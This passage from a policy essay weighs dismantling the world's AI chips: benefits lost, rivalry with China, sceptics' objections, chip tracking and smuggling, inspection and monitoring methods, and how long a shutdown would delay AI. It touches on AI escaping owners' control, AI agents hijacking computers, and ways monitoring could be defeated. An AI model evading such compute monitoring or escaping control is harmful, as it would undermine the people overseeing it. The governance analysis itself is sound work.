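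The harm to science is harder to estimate. One of Alexander's readers asked whether chemists would need quarterly visits from the United Nations to work out how a protein folds. They probably wouldn't, because protein-folding models need little computing power, as Tom's Hardware notes. A university could run them on ordinary graphics cards after governments had removed the AI chips. Somebody designing a pathogen could do the same, so removing the chips would do little to prevent one of the dangers people most often associate with AI.

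But researchers who use large general-purpose models to read papers, write code or plan experiments would have no good substitute. Governments could keep a few supervised data centres open for science and medicine, which would save some of the benefit with a small fraction of today's computing power. They would then have to decide which scientists deserved access, and guard the sites against theft and use by their own militaries.

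### Dangers that AI might reduce

Dario Amodei's father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a sixth of those deaths, each year that AI is delayed would lead to 10 million deaths, and a ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than the Second World War.

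The argument holds even if AI would prevent far fewer deaths than predicted. The prediction may be too high, because new drugs still need clinical trials, which take years however quickly a drug is discovered, and poor countries often wait a long time for medicines that rich ones already have. But preventing even one death in sixty would save a million people a year, and the people who would die because of the delay matter as much as anyone AI might kill.

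Other problems would also get worse in the meantime. Falling birth rates will leave many countries with fewer workers to support more pensioners, and AI might make up for the lost labor. Engineered diseases will become easier to make as laboratory equipment gets cheaper, even if AI doesn't advance. AI could help doctors develop vaccines faster. Someone who thinks humanity faces several serious dangers in the next fifty years has a reason to want powerful AI early, provided it is safe.

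AI might also defend people against other AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls carefully built systems some of the best tools for stopping careless or malicious ones. Raus, a writing fellow at Young Voices, similarly argued in Townhall in September 2026 that people alarmed by the cyberattack on Hugging Face should want businesses to have the latest AI for their own protection. This argument is persuasive as long as attackers have AI. If governments removed the hardware everywhere, attackers would lose most of theirs too. The danger is an uneven removal, which would leave criminals with downloaded models on hidden chips while hospitals and banks had nothing comparable.

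The best reply to the whole argument is that the benefits and the danger come from the same abilities. An AI that could cure most diseases in a decade would have to be better at research than any human team, and it could do a great deal of harm if its aims were wrong. So anyone who makes large claims for AI medicine can't consistently dismiss the risk. Amodei doesn't dismiss it; he wants companies to slow down, and thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Extinction would also rule out the cures that a delay only postpones, though how much delay this justifies depends on how likely extinction is.

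Amodei's argument for slowing down, however, contains a serious objection to dismantling the hardware. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight. Krier likewise thinks the world would be far worse off if development had stopped at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, because people learn to make a technology safe by developing it. Plan A partly agrees, and therefore proposes to keep improving AI until it is about as capable as people can control, and only then pause.

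If governments destroyed the chips, safety researchers would gain decades to think but lose the models they need to study. A supervised research centre would help here too. The objection matters less to Krueger's plan, which doesn't depend on anyone learning to control superintelligence. He wants the stop to be indefinite, but that means also giving up the benefits indefinitely, a much larger loss than a ten-year delay would cause.

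### Rivalry with China

On 21 September 2026, Donald Trump wrote on social media, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" According to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), he then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That month the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its lead over China, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also insisted on staying ahead. Amodei shares part of this view, though he wants a slower pace and talks with China.

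The columnist Marc Thiessen makes this argument most forcefully. In the Cold War, the United States could always catch up with the Soviet Union by building more missiles. AI may be different, because better AI helps to build better AI. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks a country that fell behind might never catch up. On this view, even a short experiment with stopping would be too risky for the United States.

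If the United States scrapped all of its chips and no other country did, its share of the world's AI computing power would fall from about 72% to zero, while China's would rise from about 10% to about 36%. China could then easily take the lead, which is a nearly conclusive argument against the United States dismantling its hardware unilaterally.

Competition with China is a much weaker argument against slowing down than against removing the hardware. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow so closely. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Chinese companies make up for about half of the resulting gap by distillation (training their models on the outputs of American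 ones), and gain a little more by copying proven methods and buying older training data at low prices. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If the leader slows down, the follower loses some of the benefit.

If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. An article in The Conversation also argues that slowing American AI would slow China's.

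The case for dismantling only American hardware still fails, because Chinese companies could keep advancing without American models to learn from. Even if their progress slowed by half, they would reach the present American level in little more than a year and then pass it. The United States would need far longer than that to rebuild its chip industry if it reversed its decision.

Krueger replies that he isn't proposing this. His plan starts with an agreement between the two countries, so the argument about rivalry depends on whether China would agree and whether each side could check on the other. Raus doubts that China or other adversaries would obey such rules. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives a different reason for doubt, that China may not think it is losing. As a rising country that leads the world in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, most metals and industrial robots,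 it might not believe that a few months' lag in AI would ruin it. One of Plan A's authors replied that the country further behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China did catch up, America would want a deal more than it does now. That is fair, but if both countries expected to win, they would have less reason to sign than either point suggests.

Negotiators who proposed destroying most of the world's chips would also have to overcome Chinese distrust of American motives. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese experts see American calls to slow down and American calls to race as two ways of holding China back. It might help that America would destroy about seven times as much as China.

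Stefan Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also decide wars. And if AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. Thiessen's argument is weakest on this point, because the kind of AI that would make a lost lead permanent is also the kind most likely to escape its owner's control, so the country that won the race might not benefit for long.

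### Doubts about the danger itself

Many people don't think superintelligence is a serious threat, so these trade-offs don't arise for them. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee says he found Plan A so implausible that he hardly knew where to start, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would bring "near-omnipotence". He thinks a very clever machine would still need factories, money and cooperation, and that the disagreement over how far intelligence can replace these things is so basic that the two sides can barely discuss it. Mowshowitz disagrees with him but thinks that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. People who hold that view have even more reason to oppose destroying the chips.

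Lee could be wrong about this and still be right to reject dismantling, or the reverse. An AI could do terrible damage without being close to omnipotent. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but buying the world's AI chips to prevent it might cost about as much. The case for getting rid of the hardware depends on a much worse outcome, which raises Lee's question again of how AI would get from hacking computers to overpowering humanity.

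Krier thinks people who fear AI imagine a "Sand God", a single being with drives of its own that will inevitably try to take over. In his view, AI could become extremely capable without taking this form. He prefers researcher Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a large collection of services. Krier also doesn't expect a sudden, uncontrollable leap. He says the scenario moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and well integrated into companies, and from there to robots that build more robots.

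The reply to Krier is that the scenario doesn't assume a single AI or a sudden leap. It contains many AIs with different goals, and it forecasts that progress will accelerate smoothly over months or years. The reply also points out that engineers at AI companies talk about models' motivations all the time, because it helps them predict what the models will do. These points are reasonable but don't fully answer Krier. A collection of services would be easier to control than a population of agents with goals, and which of these AI becomes depends partly on what companies choose to build, which at the moment is agents.

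In the discussion that followed, one participant, who had helped write the scenario, suggested that sceptics like Krier don't really believe in superintelligence. Another thought they often accept that AI will be extremely capable and disagree only about what it could do in the world. The first said that in his experience, people who talk about practical obstacles usually turn out to expect much weaker AI. The distinction matters for the hardware debate because people who expect weak AI may change their minds as the models improve, while people who rely on practical obstacles could remain calm even if AI passed every test.

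Raus objects that superintelligence has no accepted definition and that a ban would rest on "flimsy metrics and emotional speculation". He would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and add narrow rules where the law has gaps. This is sensible for most of the harm AI does today, but it would not help with a disaster that left no courts to enforce the law. A supporter of dismantling the hardware would also say that the lack of a clear definition is a reason to act early. Still, Raus is right that a ban on superintelligence is hard to write without a definition. A hardware ban would not need one, but it would prohibit much more than superintelligence.

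Some academics distrust the entire style of argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* criticizes writers on human-level AI for offering sweeping visions of a transformed society while describing its institutions in very simplified ways. In *AI doomers will doom us*, a response to Yudkowsky's podcast interviews, Vivek Haldar traces the fear of AI to longtermism, the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in present decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once estimated that 10⁵⁸ human minds could exist in the future. Haldar says one can use a number that large to justify almost any suffering today in return for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

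Haldar would be right if the case depended on those future minds, but it doesn't have to. Eight billion people are alive now, and a one-in-ten chance of killing them all would be reason enough for drastic measures. The case needs the future minds only if the risk is very small. His complaint that the podcast hosts hardly challenged Yudkowsky is stronger, since people who want drastic measures should have to show that the risk isn't tiny.

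Haldar recommends instead that scientists regulate themselves, as biologists did in 1975 when they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safe ways of combining DNA from different organisms. The example is less helpful than he thinks. The biologists had held off from the riskiest experiments before they met, no trillion-dollar companies were involved, and the American government turned their recommendations into formal guidelines the following year. His other success story, the control of nuclear weapons, relied on governments, treaties and inspectors from the start.

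Sceptics and their opponents both have to consider what happens if they are wrong. One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what harm preparing for superintelligence would do if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, and guessed that Alexander would consider this the better mistake to make. That is probably right for an inspection scheme, since governments could relax the rules and owners would still have their chips. It is much harder to argue for dismantling. If AI was never going to be dangerous, the world would have destroyed some of its most advanced factories and gone without a useful technology for a decade or more, without ever learning that this had been unnecessary.

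## Whether governments could find and shut down the hardware

To get rid of AI hardware, governments would have to stop factories from making more of it, find the chips that companies already own, and confirm that rival countries had done the same. Stopping production would be by far the easiest of these tasks.

### Stopping production

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates 35 measures by whether the necessary technology exists. Spotting a new fab under construction gets the top rating, and so does closing a fab in a way that other countries can confirm. An advanced fab uses as much electricity as a small city, so a rival could tell from satellite pictures and power data whether it was running. Inspecting a fab that stays open gets only a middling rating, presumably because somebody has to go inside and check which designs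 it is making. If governments let TSMC go on making phone chips, they could no longer check on it from a distance.

How long a closure would hold back production depends on the company. For ASML, ten years is a reasonable guess. It delivered its first prototype EUV machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers did not begin mass production with EUV until about 2019. A newcomer could move faster because it would know that the design works and might hire some of ASML's engineers, but it would also need a substitute for Zeiss's mirrors, which nobody else can make to the same standard. Chipmakers could keep using the few hundred EUV machines they already own, though these would gradually break down without ASML's spare parts and technicians.

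TSMC would be quicker to replace. Samsung and Intel already have EUV machines, so closing TSMC alone would delay chipmaking only by the few years that TSMC is ahead of them. TSMC also does most of the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative of comparable scale. But packaging needs less specialized machinery than lithography, and other firms could probably build enough capacity in two or three years. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would all have to stop making high-bandwidth memory, because any one of them could expand to replace the other two. A new supplier would then probably need several years to match them.

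These guesses assume that the rest of the supply chain still works. If governments closed all of it, each newcomer would have to wait for suppliers that were also starting from nothing, so the estimate in *If Anyone Builds It* of a decade or more for a full rebuild is plausible.

### How far China has come

China is the most likely place for a replacement to appear. Its best manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines and is stuck on technology that TSMC introduced in 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can get from its suppliers, the council expects the computing power Huawei produces to fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 fit that estimate, with 132,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 2.96 million for Nvidia, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*.

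Chinese engineers are making progress. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking 384 of them through its own network, which has a little less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a usable chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

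A worldwide ban on production would need China's agreement, even though China makes only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. If every other manufacturer closed and Huawei's suppliers continued at their 2025 rate, China would add about half a million H100-equivalents a year. Running at full speed, that many chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a week. Closing ASML would not prevent this, because SMIC makes its chips without EUV machines.

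A secret chip factory is a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complicated. That could change if better methods made much weaker chips dangerous, but even then a factory would be easier to find than a data centre full of its chips.

The longer governments wait, the more hardware they would have to find. The five largest chip designers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If their sales have since grown at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reports, they now sell about 11 million a quarter. At that rate, each week of delay would add nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents to the stock.

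### The 98.5% estimate

Kokotajlo's group estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of the chips already sold. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that most AI chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use a power station's worth of electricity. Officials would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Joint control of new chips would keep the number of untraced chips from growing. The group is quite uncertain about the 98.5% figure, and at the optimistic end of its range only 0.1% of the world's computing power would escape monitoring.

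If the world now has about 50 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% is 750,000. That is half the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. Those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four days if they ran at full speed in one place.

Alexander also applies the percentage to each country separately, which gives a less alarming answer. If China has a tenth of the world's stock, hiding 1.5% of its chips would give it about 75,000 secret H100-equivalents. The United States could hide about 540,000 at the same rate. The scenario also seems to apply the percentage nationally, since its covert project has roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. But even 75,000 is a lot, since the largest single data centre had only 80,000 as recently as August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

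Public research is still far from accounting for 98.5% of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures for the end of 2025, when Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million out of 20.2 million chips. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be about 5% of the total, more than three times the 1.5% in Plan A.

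Researchers can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Epoch AI had matched only 15% of chips to particular sites, although its catalogue has grown considerably since. Epoch AI used building permits, company documents and satellite pictures. Governments should do much better, because they could demand sales records and delivery addresses. They would also have an easy start, because the American cloud companies that own most of the chips would find it very hard to hide a large data centre from their own government.

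Officials would first have to agree on what to count. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put China's stock at 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. That is more than twice what Epoch AI's figures imply in H100-equivalents, which adjust for each chip's computing power. Most of the difference probably comes from CSIS counting weak and powerful chips equally. A country could comply with a limit based on one measure while far exceeding a limit based on the other.

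### What smuggling does to the estimate

Customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, because the recorded buyer no longer has them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That was about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Kokotajlo's group expects to lose, and about a third of China's AI computing power.

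Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sold. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000, which are close for estimates of an illegal trade, but the combined range still runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

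The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips in export records, worth only $13.4 million in total, or enough to buy about 400 H100s at their original price. C4ADS warns that its count almost certainly understates the trade, because it covers six months of government records and includes only shipments whose papers explicitly mention the chips.

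Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the public allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found about 86,000. It has not been proven that the other 50,000 went to China. Inspectors under a treaty would look for missing chips in the same way, by comparing import records with a count on site.

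Finding 98.5% of China's AI computing power may still be possible despite smuggling. Reselling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from the Chinese government, and many are probably in ordinary data centres. If China wanted a deal, it could declare them. American officials would struggle to judge whether the declaration was complete, because at the end of 2025 the estimate of smuggled computing power was uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents, while 1.5% of China's total was about 30,000. Finding 98.5% looks attainable for the United States and its allies, but optimistic for China unless Chinese officials help with the search.

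### How one country could check on another

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware agreement into preventing violations at monitored sites, preventing the diversion of new chips, and finding hidden chips. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the detail concerned monitored sites. Officials can cut the power to those sites if monitoring fails, but they have no such fallback for hidden chips. If inspectors cannot find them, the agreement covers only what each country chooses to declare.

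Inspectors would begin by comparing factories' production records with what each country had declared, and would investigate any difference. Public estimates are rough, but manufacturers have exact figures for their own sales. China might not trust figures from an American company such as Nvidia, so its inspectors would want to compare them with TSMC's packaging records and the memory makers' deliveries. To conceal a large shipment, a company would have to get several other firms, in different countries, to falsify their accounts in the same way.

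Satellites let a country look for data centres without permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several, partly because companies' own announcements are unreliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually pick out a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, since it needs about 10 megawatts and an unusual amount of cooling for its size. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. Electricity records can also help find data centres, but they require the power company's cooperation and cannot by themselves distinguish AI from other steady industrial uses.

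The limit of 10,000 is based on one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think that other countries could not rule out a data centre of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

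All this is far above the limit of 16 H100s in the treaty from Scher and colleagues. To find clusters of between 16 and 10,000 H100s, officials would have to rely on sales records and informants. A small cluster needs few staff, so a whistleblower is unlikely. But a government that wanted to hide 750,000 H100-equivalents in sites of 10,000 each would need 75 sites, with builders, technicians and electricity contracts for each. Rewards for informants would be well worth the money in that case. The Institute for Progress also recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power abroad without the other country's help, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

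### Inspectors instead of new technology

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments could restrict AI together using today's monitoring technology, though others think they must wait for something better. They propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to the buildings, code, internal messages and records of what the chips were doing. Most AI companies already log their experiments and what employees do on their computers, so the inspectors could use existing systems.

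Companies would object that rivals could steal their secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined government can already steal most of them by hacking or by bribing employees. That is probably true of many companies, but a president might still find it hard to defend giving Chinese officials what they would otherwise have to steal. The proposal is also better suited to checking known companies than to finding unknown ones. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on production records, satellites and electricity data, all of which have limits.

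The best evidence that governments could find and shut down the hardware comes from nuclear arms control. American and Russian inspectors spent years visiting each other's bases to count warheads, even though neither country trusted the other. AI chips would be easier to count in one respect, because private companies sold nearly all of them and kept records of the sales, while each government built its own warheads in secret. But there are tens of millions of chips, and they are much easier to buy through a front company than warheads are.

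Military sites would be the hardest to inspect. A government may keep AI chips at sites it would never let foreigners enter, and it may refuse entry even where there are none. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that satellite pictures, power supplies and purchase records could show that chips had not gone to such a site, without anybody going inside. This would give reasonable reassurance about a large data centre but very little about a small one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how the two powers would check each other's enforcement to later work, so their fairly hopeful view of production and monitored sites assumes that both governments are honest.

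### Destroyed, switched-off and monitored chips

Destroyed chips are the easiest to verify, because an inspector who confirms that a chip is genuine and watches a machine shred it doesn't need to monitor it afterward. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, with the other side's inspectors watching. There are far more AI chips than there were missiles, but they come in racks of dozens, so destroying them would take a long time without being complicated.

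Switching a chip off is nearly as easy to check on any given day. A chip without power cannot compute, and the inspector does not need to understand the owner's software or see any secrets. *The Closing Window* treats this as a last resort for governments that do not trust the monitoring, because the owners lose all the benefits of running existing AI. Inspectors or cameras would also have to stay for as long as the agreement lasted. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and cameras from a nuclear reactor that had been shut since 1994, and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor about two months later. Other countries knew at once, but that did not stop it. A data centre in good condition would probably restart sooner.

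Monitoring a chip that is still running is much harder, because inspectors have to establish what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. One experimental method recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. Ansari would accept equipment that reveals tampering even if it cannot prevent it. International nuclear inspectors use seals in this way.

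Estimates of when good monitoring could be ready vary widely. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A within one or two years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that serious efforts could make it possible to verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into wide enough use.

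Most of this disagreement is about where the equipment would go. Putting a meter inside a chip means designing a new chip and waiting for it to replace the old ones, whereas governments could add outside equipment to existing data centres. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, describes an outside system that engineers could in principle build from parts already on sale. It still depends on guards and inspectors to check that nobody has miswired or tampered with the equipment. So the shorter estimates are believable, but only for sites where both countries can station people permanently.

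Dismantling the chips avoids this problem, but governments would still have to find them first, and shredding 98.5% of them would leave the other 1.5% intact.

Governments could also combine the methods by switching the chips off at once, which needs little preparation, then counting them, and destroying them only after both sides were satisfied with the count. This would stop AI development quickly and give governments some time to reconsider before doing anything irreversible. It would also avoid a situation in which one country had destroyed its chips while the other had only promised to.

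### What would close the option

Barnett identifies three hardware developments that could take this choice away from governments. They might lose track of existing chips or of new production, or AI developers might learn to defeat the monitoring. Barnett calls the first two difficult to reverse and the third reversible. If monitoring fails, governments can still demand full access to what the chips are doing or have the owners switch them off. The failure of monitoring matters little to someone who wants the chips destroyed.

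Losing track of existing chips is the most serious of the three for any plan to remove them. *The Closing Window* distinguishes between chips in secret facilities and chips spread among a great many owners. A government could declare the chips it had hidden if its leaders wanted to. But no single decision could recover chips that had spread very widely, and Barnett thinks this might be effectively irreversible. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Safety depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, which can rise even while their share of the total falls.

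New production should stay easy to track for some years, because new methods of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett wants governments to preserve this advantage by allowing exports of advanced chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later. But export controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own equipment. If the prototype in Shenzhen leads to working factories, there will be a second supply chain that American and European governments cannot control.

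Barnett also recommends that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would keep the chips in fewer places but make small companies more dependent on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Governments could also require new chips to report their location securely in order to work. Barnett and colleagues gave that technology their lowest rating in 2025, so it would have to be developed first. The requirement would not affect chips already on the market, but if the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 60% of the stock a year from now will be in chips that have not yet been made.

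These measures work better if they start early. Barnett warns that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so there may be no clear sign that it is too late. States that expect a ban could also stockpile chips before it takes effect. It would be wise to start registering chips before negotiations begin, because negotiations could take a long time.

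## How much time the loss of the hardware would buy

Dismantling the hardware would delay advanced AI without ending it. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a stock of chips that is too small for a dangerous model today may be large enough in a few years. People would also still have the published research and copies of today's models, and somebody could eventually rebuild the chip factories. The length of the delay depends mainly on how many chips are left and how fast training methods improve without the lost chips.

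### How fast methods improve

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same ability. Despite the name, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it comes from better training data. At threefold progress a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

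*The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The lowest comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6.

The figure of 60 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of ability levels, Scher measured the yearly fall in the least computation that any model had used to reach it. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was about 60-fold, and the median was 16-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

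A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that two inefficient models had inflated the result. Scher left them out and still got 44, and the median didn't change. The critic was right that the method is shaky, since estimates for single ability levels range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. Newer models may also score better partly because developers train them with the tests in mind. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low for what Scher was measuring. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and its author says the number might change from one day to the next.

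Scher measured how quickly developers match what an earlier model can already do, often by training on that model's outputs. No such outputs exist for an ability that no model has yet, so progress at the frontier is probably slower.

### The basic calculation

Suppose governments removed 99% of the world's AI computing power, and the largest possible training run shrank in proportion. Training methods would have to become 100 times as efficient before anyone could train a model as good as the best one at the time of the shutdown. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, that would take log 100 ÷ log r years, which is about 4.2 years for r = 3, 2 years for r = 10 and 1.1 years for r = 60.

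The best models of the day would survive the loss of the hardware. *The Closing Window* points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. If 1% of the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents survived, those 500,000 could run tens of thousands of copies of such a model at once. People who had kept chips would therefore have today's AI the whole time, and the more important question is when somebody could build something better.

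The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so in three years it would grow 125-fold. Without new chips, better methods would have to make up for both that lost growth and the hundredfold loss of hardware, a factor of 12,500 in all. The right-hand column of the table gives the resulting delay to an ability that would otherwise have arrived in three years.

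| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to regain the old level | Delay to an ability three years away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

The slower rates are more relevant to the right-hand column because developers could not catch up by copying a better model. A delay of four to nine years therefore looks more likely than a delay of two, provided governments find 99% of the hardware and stop anyone from making more.

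The time bought also depends on whether the surviving chips are in one place. Epoch AI found that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to leading models, so losing 99% of the world's chips would not necessarily shrink the largest training run by 99%. If one government had secretly gathered all 500,000 surviving H100-equivalents, it would have a third of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest data centre today. A threefold improvement in its methods would make up the difference, and that would take a year even at the slowest rate in the table. Inspectors should therefore look for large hidden sites first, even if most of the missing chips are in small ones.

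### Why the delay could be longer

All these estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power each year. They need computing power for experiments, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Some improvements also become more valuable as training runs grow.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the modern transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. If that trend held up to 10²³ FLOP, still well below the largest training runs of 2023, the gain would be more than 20,000 times. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

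So the apparent progress came largely from two old ideas whose benefits grew with computing power, rather than from a steady supply of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the growth in computing power. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might make methods only 20 times as efficient, a gain of about 35% a year. At that pace, they would need 15 years to become 100 times as efficient.

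This is an extreme case, because even with 1% of today's hardware, a developer could train a model using hundreds of millions of times more computation than 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The large gains are therefore extrapolated across five powers of ten, and they leave out most of the recent progress from better data.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that if the growth of computing power halved, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would halve too. Taken literally, this means that AI would stop improving once computing power stopped growing. That is hard to believe, at least for the first few years, because researchers would still have untried ideas. Epoch AI also points out that models kept improving through a recent year in which the computation used for training grew little. Research seems more likely to slow considerably than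 to stop.

### Why the delay could be shorter

AI systems could do the research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what happens if AI takes over more and more research tasks while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI learns to do new research tasks fast enough and also gets more research out of each chip fast enough. Recent trends suggest that AI is probably learning new tasks fast enough, while the efficiency gains are borderline. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations that allowed for the uncertainty in these trends.

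In this model, removing most of the chips would not change the 49%, which depends on rates of improvement, not the amount of hardware. Any acceleration would start slowly, though, because there would be far fewer automated researchers at first. Tadepalli leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new models, which would be very scarce after a shutdown. The real chance in a world without large data centres is therefore probably well below 49%. Even with today's hardware and fully automated research, Epoch AI's author puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year at only about 15%.

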